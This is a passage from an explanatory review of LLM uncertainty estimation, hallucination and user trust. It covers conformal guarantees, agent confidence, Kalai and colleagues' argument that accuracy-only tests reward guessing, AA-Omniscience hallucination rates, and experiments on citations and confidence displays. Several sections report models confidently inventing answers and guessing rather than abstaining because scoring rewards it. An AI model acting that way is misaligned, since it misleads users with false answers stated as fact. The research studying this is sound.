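If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the ranking. At most ten of those positions are below the cut-off, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but a poor signal produces large sets, and a set with all four options doesn't help the user choose between them. The guarantee applies to the average over questions, so a set could contain the right answer 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

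Shen used a related method to guarantee a limit on the error rate among the answers a model gives, which is closer to what most users want. The model answers when its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise passes the question to a person. The developer chooses the cut-off using a statistical bound that allows for luck in a small sample. For example, 20 correct answers in a row show only that the error rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

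With 200 test questions, the method approved three of the 22 combinations of model and task when the error limit was 20%, and none when it was 10%. In one of the three, Qwen2.5 14B answered 43.6% of new questions about common misconceptions and got 14.2% of those answers wrong.

Both guarantees assume that future questions resemble the test questions. Shen also took cut-offs that kept errors within 20% on science questions and applied them to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the limit. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions, and about half of its answers were wrong. A hospital that tested a model on exam questions would therefore have no guarantee for the questions patients ask.

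### Long answers and agents

Most of these methods give one score to a short answer. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim. The scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. But with two questions per claim, an answer with ten claims would need 60 extra short answers.

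*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes an alternative that generates 25 complete answers and checks whether each one supports, contradicts or does not address a claim. The developer can reuse the same 25 answers for every claim. However, the entropy measures only how evenly the answers divide between the three groups, so it is zero whether all 25 support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

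Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, raise the further problem of combining the confidence of each step. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several options, including the average, the lowest value, the last value and the product. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, with 95% confidence in nine of them and 50% in the fourth:

| Way of combining | Confidence in the whole task |
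|---|---|
| Last step | 95% |
| Average | 90.5% |
| Lowest step | 50% |
| Product | 32% |

Multiplying the confidence figures for each step gives the agent's overall chance of success if every step must succeed and each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier steps worked. The result is too low if the agent can notice and correct mistakes. Averaging the figures makes it harder to see which step needs attention.

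In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested three kinds of confidence signal on tasks where five models used software tools over several turns. The performance of probability-based signals depended heavily on how the researchers combined the steps. Among the methods that need little computation, asking the model to assess the whole attempt worked best in most cases. Repeating the whole task and comparing the attempts was often the best method overall, but it takes the most computation and isn't always possible, since an agent shouldn't repeatedly send an e-mail or make a payment just to test its consistency.

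### Confidence scores in products

OpenAI prefers to express doubt in words, so ChatGPT users probably won't see a score beside each answer. Developers who want scores can buy or build them. TypeSafe sells access to Jev, a decision-making model that it says it trained with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". According to *Narrow Decision Models*, the details of that training are not public. Hayes and colleagues used Jev without further training to judge whether other models' answers were right. It had an AUROC of 0.666 and an ECE of 0.133, and they concluded that it didn't provide a usable signal. However, they were comparing Jev with their own system, on a task Jev may not have been built for.

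Pinocchio is free software that adds a confidence score to a chatbot service's output with two extra lines of code. A company could use the score to decide when to ask the user a clarifying question, block a risky action or send a case to a person. The developers warn that the scores may be wrong on new kinds of data and recommend first testing the software on labelled examples from the intended use. On four models that weren't included in its training, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.259, and rescaling the scores with 100 labelled examples reduced that to 0.076.

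## Why models guess, and what fewer hallucinations cost

A reliable confidence signal reduces false statements only if the model declines to answer when its confidence is low, but many models guess instead. In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for context.

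Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to introduce a two-part explanation. The paper, published in Nature in April 2026, develops the argument of a preprint that Kalai and colleagues released in September 2025. Pretraining, the initial stage of next-word prediction, produces a model that invents facts it never learned. Later training doesn't fully correct this, because the tests that developers watch most closely reward guessing.

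### Writing answers and judging them

The first part compares writing a valid response with judging whether a given response is valid. Judging looks easier, since it needs only a yes or a no. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly must also make errors when it writes.

They imagine a list of every plausible response to a question, sorted into valid responses and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The judging test is half valid responses, drawn from text like the training text, and half errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The result is a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

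error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ errors) − δ

The 2 appears because each kind of response makes up half of the judging test. The next term is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own output lands above the cut-off and how often text like the training text does.

Suppose the training text leaves out one person's birthday, although text of that kind would normally state it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, that probability is 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. When the model is used to judge answers, it therefore rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and misclassifies half of the test. No response is above the cut-off, so δ is zero and the limit is 2 × 0.5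 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error. All of its output is above the cut-off and none of the training-style text is, so δ rises to 1. The right-hand side then becomes negative, so the theorem holds even with no errors.

The theorem therefore limits only models with a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would bring the model closer to its training text, and pretraining rewards such changes. Post-training has a different aim. Kalai and colleagues say a finished assistant ought to be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline to answer where the training text would have stated a date.

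This sense of calibration differs from how well stated confidence matches accuracy. An assistant that declines to give unknown birthdays has a large δ, but it can still be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

### Facts that appear only once

The next step is to estimate how many facts a model hasn't learned, which is hard because those facts are missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues use a method from the mathematician Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

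Suppose a training text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two strangers' birthdays once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention would concern someone new. The model may well remember the strangers' birthdays, but the single mentions matter because they indicate how many other birthdays it has never seen.

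For arbitrary facts such as these, the paper proves the following limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are one-offs, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. With 20% one-offs, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the limit is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, which makes the limit negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also show that some training method can achieve an error rate close to *s* with a δ of zero, so the limit is nearly as high as it could be.

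The one-off share is a percentage of mentions, so it is 20% in the example even though two of the four people appear only once. The predicted error rate applies to someone who asks about each person in proportion to how often the text mentions them. A user who mostly asks about obscure people should expect more errors.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that its questions resemble those the model will face, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that no fact can be worked out from another. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic, but expect error rates to be even higher where it fails. The last assumption suits birthdays better than nationalities, which a model can often guess from people's names. The general pattern still seems sound. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, since the training text repeats them constantly. Kalai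 and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, δ and hallucination.

One-off facts don't explain every hallucination. Published papers usually appear several times in the training text, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They illustrate this kind of failure with an old type of model that predicted each word from the previous two. It can't complete both "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." correctly, because it uses only the words "out of" in each case. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

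### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores less than abstaining, and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests used by four leaderboards, and only one test, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points out of 10 for not helping the user, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that reduces hallucinations but lowers accuracy appears to make a model worse.

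The standard remedy is to deduct points for errors, as in the earlier example where a three-point penalty gave a correctness threshold of 75%. If a right answer still earns one point and an error costs *L*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0

Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the threshold is

*t* = *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

The table shows how the threshold affects a model that is 60% sure of an answer.

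| Penalty (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% likely to be right would gain 0.6 points on average from right answers and lose 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points from wrong ones, so it should abstain. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0.75 points for abstaining, since answering would earn only 0.6 on average. Either method helps only if the model's 60% estimate is accurate. If the model were really right 80% of the time, it would be withholding answers that it should give.

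Error penalties are an old idea, and the paper's main addition is to state them in the question, as an "open rubric". A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

### The experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They compared ordinary answers with a consistency check, in which a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

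The table shows average scores per 100 questions.

| Model | Scoring rules stated | No penalty, ordinary | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, ordinary | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| | Yes | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| | Yes | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| | Yes | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
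| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |
| | Yes | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

When the question didn't state the rules and errors carried no penalty, the check lowered all four scores, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores, whether or not the question stated the rules. Stating the rules also raised the models' ordinary scores under the same penalty, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4.

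The small gains when the rules were stated and wrong answers carried no penalty are less relevant to hallucination. Because the models were told never to abstain, the researchers replaced the check with a step where the model picked the better of its two answers. That improves accuracy slightly, but it doesn't show that a test without penalties can reward abstaining.

The models were overconfident even when told the rules. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

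### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing will still matter even if search and larger models improve accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and accuracy scores would still reward a guess. Removing errors from the training text and adding examples of abstention would not be enough either, because their theorem already assumes error-free text and allows it to contain abstentions.

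Another response is to create more tests for hallucination, or to use the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam already reports. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gives every answer with 0% confidence has perfect calibration if all its answers are false, and the worst possible calibration if they are all true.

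Critics of the remedy have focused on its effects. Wei Xing's objection is commercial, while Yona and colleagues argue that models should flag doubtful answers instead of withholding them. The Nature paper partly concedes this second point. It describes its division of responses into right, wrong and abstained as deliberately simple, and says tests should also handle phrases such as "I would guess". It also concedes that real users rarely specify how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model could follow stated rules well in a test and still guess too often in conversation.

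The experiment shows which techniques a scoring system favours, but the argument about incentives also needs evidence that developers would change their models if the scoring changed. Recent changes to a prominent leaderboard offer a partial test. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (2026) now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a factual test and another 5% to avoiding wrong guesses on it. This is close to the reform that Kalai and colleagues want, because guessing now affects a model's overall score.

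### Current hallucination rates

The factual test behind those weights is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed to measure both what models know and how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, models answer without search or other tools, and a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

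The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model gets wrong or declines, and it is easily mistaken for the share of all responses that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. Its hallucination rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, although only 6% of its responses are false. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72. Its rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, although it gives more false answers than the first model.

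The table gives recent results for five models. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares marked "about" are calculated from the firm's published rates, accuracy figures and net scores. A net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

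| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 65–79% | about 12–21% | about 9–14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |

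The ranges for GPT-6.2 Astra reflect its rank, since only Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

Fable 5.2 and Argon have opposite policies on guessing. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 31 more right than Argon and about ten more wrong. Which is better depends on how many points are deducted for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67, against 54 for Carbon, 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Argon. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2 and Carbon would be roughly level at 43 and 44. With a nine-point penalty, Argon would lead with about 29, and Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29. These calculations assume that the models would behave the same under any penalty, but Kalai and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would abstain more if told the penalty was higher.

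The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one that it now declines, its rate would rise from 12 out of 21 (57%) to 12 out of 20 (60%) with no extra errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is higher than the 50% that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6 Astra in October, but this doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models are getting worse, because the newer model may know more. The increase does show that the newer model declines a smaller share of the questions it can't answer correctly.

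A model that knows little can also have a very low hallucination rate. In an older set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B ranked first with a rate of 1%.

The leading models have become much more reliable on this kind of question. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The best net score soon afterwards was Gemini 3 Pro's 13, as reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised set of questions, on which models score two points lower on average, so easier questions don't explain the improvement. Individual rates are harder to compare across versions. For example, Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions in September and 4% on the new ones in October.

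### What retrieval, reasoning and abstention training contribute

With retrieval, a model has to guess on fewer questions. Retrieval can't help when no document contains the answer, and the model may misreport what it finds, as the citation audits showed. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

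Reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer. Language models often miscount the letters in a word because they process it in fragments instead of single letters, and spelling the word out first can prevent the mistake. But a model can't work out a person's birthday by reasoning if it has never been given the date. All four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment were reasoning models, and without stated rules they gave wrong answers to 28% to 47% of the questions.

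More reasoning effort seems to have mixed effects on answers to factual questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum effort, and its net score rises from 64 to 67, so it gives more right answers without giving more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort in October. Longer reasoning may sometimes lead a model to guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer, but a change to the model between the two measurements could also explain the difference.

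Abstention training rewards "I don't know" over a wrong answer. This changes what a model does when it lacks knowledge, but doesn't add any knowledge. Training for calibrated confidence also helps by giving the model an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, which it can compare with the threshold for answering.

Declining to answer more often may have lowered Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the older version of the test was 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, even though Argon scored 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index as a whole. Argon may withhold some answers that the earlier model would have guessed correctly, though the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-6 Astra was 13 points more accurate than Argon on the same version of the test, but its hallucination rate was 51%,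 against Argon's 15%. Their net scores were almost the same, at 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon.

### The right answers a model withholds

Kalai and colleagues' experiment measured this tradeoff directly. Without stated rules, the consistency check removed both wrong and right answers. The figures below are per 100 questions and are calculated from the scores in the earlier table, so each could be off by a point or two.

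| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 |

For every model, the errors avoided outnumbered the right answers lost. GPT-5 avoided about four errors for each right answer it lost, while Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. A more accurate model stands to lose more right answers, because more of its doubtful answers are right.

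In OpenAI's earlier comparison on SimpleQA, a small GPT-5 model made far fewer errors than o4-mini but was slightly less accurate, because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and also told both models to guess, since errors carried no penalty. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

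GPT-5-mini could therefore have correctly answered about 6 more questions in every 100. But guessing also raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%, adding nearly ten wrong answers for each extra right one. Declining those questions was better unless a right answer did more than about ten times as much good as a wrong answer did harm. The balance between right and wrong guesses was closer for Claude Opus 4.5. It had declined about a third of the ordinary questions, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it could have correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions it declined.

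The number of correct answers lost per error avoided rises as the confidence threshold for answering gets stricter. Suppose a well-calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 20% on the last 20.

| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 66 | 14 | 4 |
| 75% | 54 | 6 | 16 |
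| 90% | 38 | 2 | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% avoids 16 errors and loses only four right answers. Raising it from 75% to 90% avoids four errors and loses 16 right answers. A medical service might accept the second trade-off, but it would make a general-purpose chatbot much less useful.

Yona and colleagues' simulation showed that the number of right answers lost for each error avoided also depends on discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example, the model declines 20 questions, losing four right answers and avoiding 16 errors. If its confidence were no better than chance, declining 20 questions would on average lose 14 right answers and avoid only six errors.

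## What people do with sources and confidence signals

A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't help people who ignore or misread it. Researchers have used interviews, surveys, experiments and, much less often, recordings of ordinary browsing to study how people respond to such signals.

### What people say they want

The broadest study is by Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta. They interviewed eight Americans in March 2025, surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users in May, and ran an experiment with another 5,151 in June.

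The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. They all thought it would be useful to know how confident the chatbot was. Several said they would use this to decide how much to check, which the argument for selective checking depends on. But as described earlier, they disagreed about what a confidence percentage measures, so the same figure could lead one person to check and another not to.

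Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, though some found a number vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated it. They also wanted sources alongside the confidence figure. Some thought one credible source was enough, while another suggested at least ten. One said she probably wouldn't check the sources if she was in a rush.

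In the survey, 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, the largest share for any of the ten topics. The figure was 77% for legal advice, 72% for financial decisions, 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. About four in five respondents had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

Of the 1,000 respondents, 947 said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said online. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common, perhaps because it doesn't occur to most users.

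### How often people check

People may overstate how often they check sources, so records of their behaviour are better evidence. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, 12,593 of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages.

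People also clicked on ordinary results less often when Google showed a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google showed them more often for questions and long searches, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. Pew recovered the summaries by repeating the searches in April and collected no more than three links from each, so it probably missed some clicks on the sources they cited. But even if the true rate of those clicks were several times higher, people would still rarely open the sources. Many of the searches were probably about things too minor to check.

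People check more in experiments. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. In an experiment at Penn State University, nearly half of the people given a button for verifying an AI system's health claims used it, according to the university's own report, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

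| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Visits to a page with an AI summary in which the user clicked on a cited source | 1% |
| Participants' own questions in an experiment (Ding and colleagues) | Answers with citations where the participant hovered over one | 9.8% |
| Health claims in an experiment (McVerry) | Participants who verified the information when given the option | Nearly half |
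| Survey (Warren and colleagues) | People who said they checked answers some of the time | 94.7% |

These figures differ partly because they count different things. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked fewer than 10% of the answers. A person can truthfully claim to check sometimes while leaving most answers unchecked. Participants in an experiment also know researchers are watching and may pay more attention than usual. The Pew figures come from ordinary use, while all the other findings in this section come from surveys, interviews or staged tasks.

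### How signals affect trust

Warren and colleagues tested whether sources and confidence signals change what people think of an answer. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions contained a wrong answer. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

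Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one of five signals:

- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

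All the signals had small effects. The type of signal explained less than half a percent of the variation in ratings, and the ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no signal. Small labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. The lower trust doesn't make percentages a worse design, because half the percentages shown were 30%, which discourages trust, and half the answers were wrong.

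Among participants who saw a confidence signal, the level of confidence affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. On average, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62.

Learning whether the answer was right had a much larger effect. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The differences between types of signal disappeared.

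Trust also fell further after high confidence than after low confidence (by 0.57 points against 0.41, averaged over right and wrong answers). The size of this difference depended on whether the answer was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. They suggest that chatbots should lean towards caution when stating confidence. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because whether the answer was right changed the difference only slightly. People who saw high confidence may also have started with more trust, in which case their trust had further to fall.

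The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so following the signals would have misled people as often as it helped them. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive a signal is, but can't show whether a reliable one would help people make better decisions. Participants also saw only one example, in a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources or learn whether the signal was reliable.

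In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a working chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. One citation raised trust about as much as five did. Irrelevant citations, taken from other people's questions, also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

Even the relevant citations came from a Google search for text that GPT-4 had already written. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were right, so the extra trust may often have been deserved. But an irrelevant citation is no reason to trust an answer more, so any trust it adds is a mistake.

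Tone can be persuasive too. In the Penn State experiment, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a prompt and received a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger is more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

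The researchers also varied the help participants got with checking. Some saw only a warning icon, some could click a button to check the claim, some had to click it to continue and some got no help. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, a problem that also affects Ding and colleagues' finding that people who checked citations trusted the answers less.

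### Whether people catch more errors

To test whether people make better decisions, researchers give them answers already known to be right or wrong and record which ones they accept. Trust ratings don't show whether decisions improve.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 Americans to check details that a language model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife research. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs most similar to the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

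The table shows the results per 100 answers, assuming exactly 30 were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Help with checking | Average time | Correct judgements | Wrong answers caught (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86 | 22 | 6 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83 | 24 | 11 |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81 | 12 | 1 |

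Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. People who read the explanations accepted nearly everything, so they missed 18 of the 30 wrong answers. Those who saw the passages missed only about six, but they also rejected 11 right answers, perhaps because the passages didn't always contain enough information to confirm them.

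In these figures, people with retrieved passages catch 12 more errors than people with explanations, but they also reject 10 more right answers. Passages are therefore better when accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer. For details that summarized or combined several parts of an article, people who had the full text judged more accurately than those who had an explanation.

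The study's design probably made the explanations look worse than they could be. The researchers told participants that another AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer, though it sometimes disagreed with the answer anyway. A model asked to look for errors might have helped people find more of them. The researchers also excluded data from people who didn't open the supporting material often enough, so the results measure how well people check answers when they use the material, but not how many people would use it.

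*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on problems too hard for most participants to solve. Each of the 125 participants, all high school graduates, saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

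| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers. The model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points, and the summary slightly improved people's judgements of both right and wrong answers. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point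 improvement from the two-sided version could be due to chance.

Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They also accepted more wrong answers when they saw that argument than in any other condition, so choosing a design by asking users what they find helpful is risky.

Both Irons and colleagues and Palod and colleagues gave people explanations without sources. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations in a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues report that participants in that experiment who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

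### Warnings and rejected right answers

A warning can reduce overreliance just by making people more suspicious of every answer. Suppose a reader sees 100 answers, 80 of them right, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A general warning then lowers both rates to 70%.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2 | 8 |
| General warning | 6 | 24 |

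With the warning, the reader catches four more errors but also rejects 16 more right answers. If a study counted only the errors, the warning would look like a success. The Penn State experiment couldn't measure how often readers reject right answers, because every answer in it was false.

Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers. Palod and colleagues say the methods tested in the same experiment reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on right answers.

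Small differences in wording can also change how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version, along the lines of "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. Developers therefore can't assume that two phrases with the same meaning will have the same effect.

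### Highlighting, numbers and words

Highlighting could show which claim is doubtful, which a single score doesn't do. For *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Dugan and colleagues showed 104 employees of a technology company several ways of marking up an answer about Beyoncé's films. About half the answer was wrong, and the correct information appeared in a paragraph below it.

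The employees' favourite design coloured each phrase from red to green according to how well the paragraph supported it. They found the answer easier to check with these colours than with no markings, and they trusted the system more. Numbered references and highlighted passages in the source also raised trust. The researchers measured opinions but did not test whether people found the errors. Everyone saw the unmarked version first, so some of the improvement may have come from growing familiar with the answer.

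Villavicencio and colleagues measured how 192 people behaved with a more realistic signal. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four of them right, and they could also search the web or open links. Some saw no signal, while others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, separate scores for each step in the argument, or red shading on individual words.

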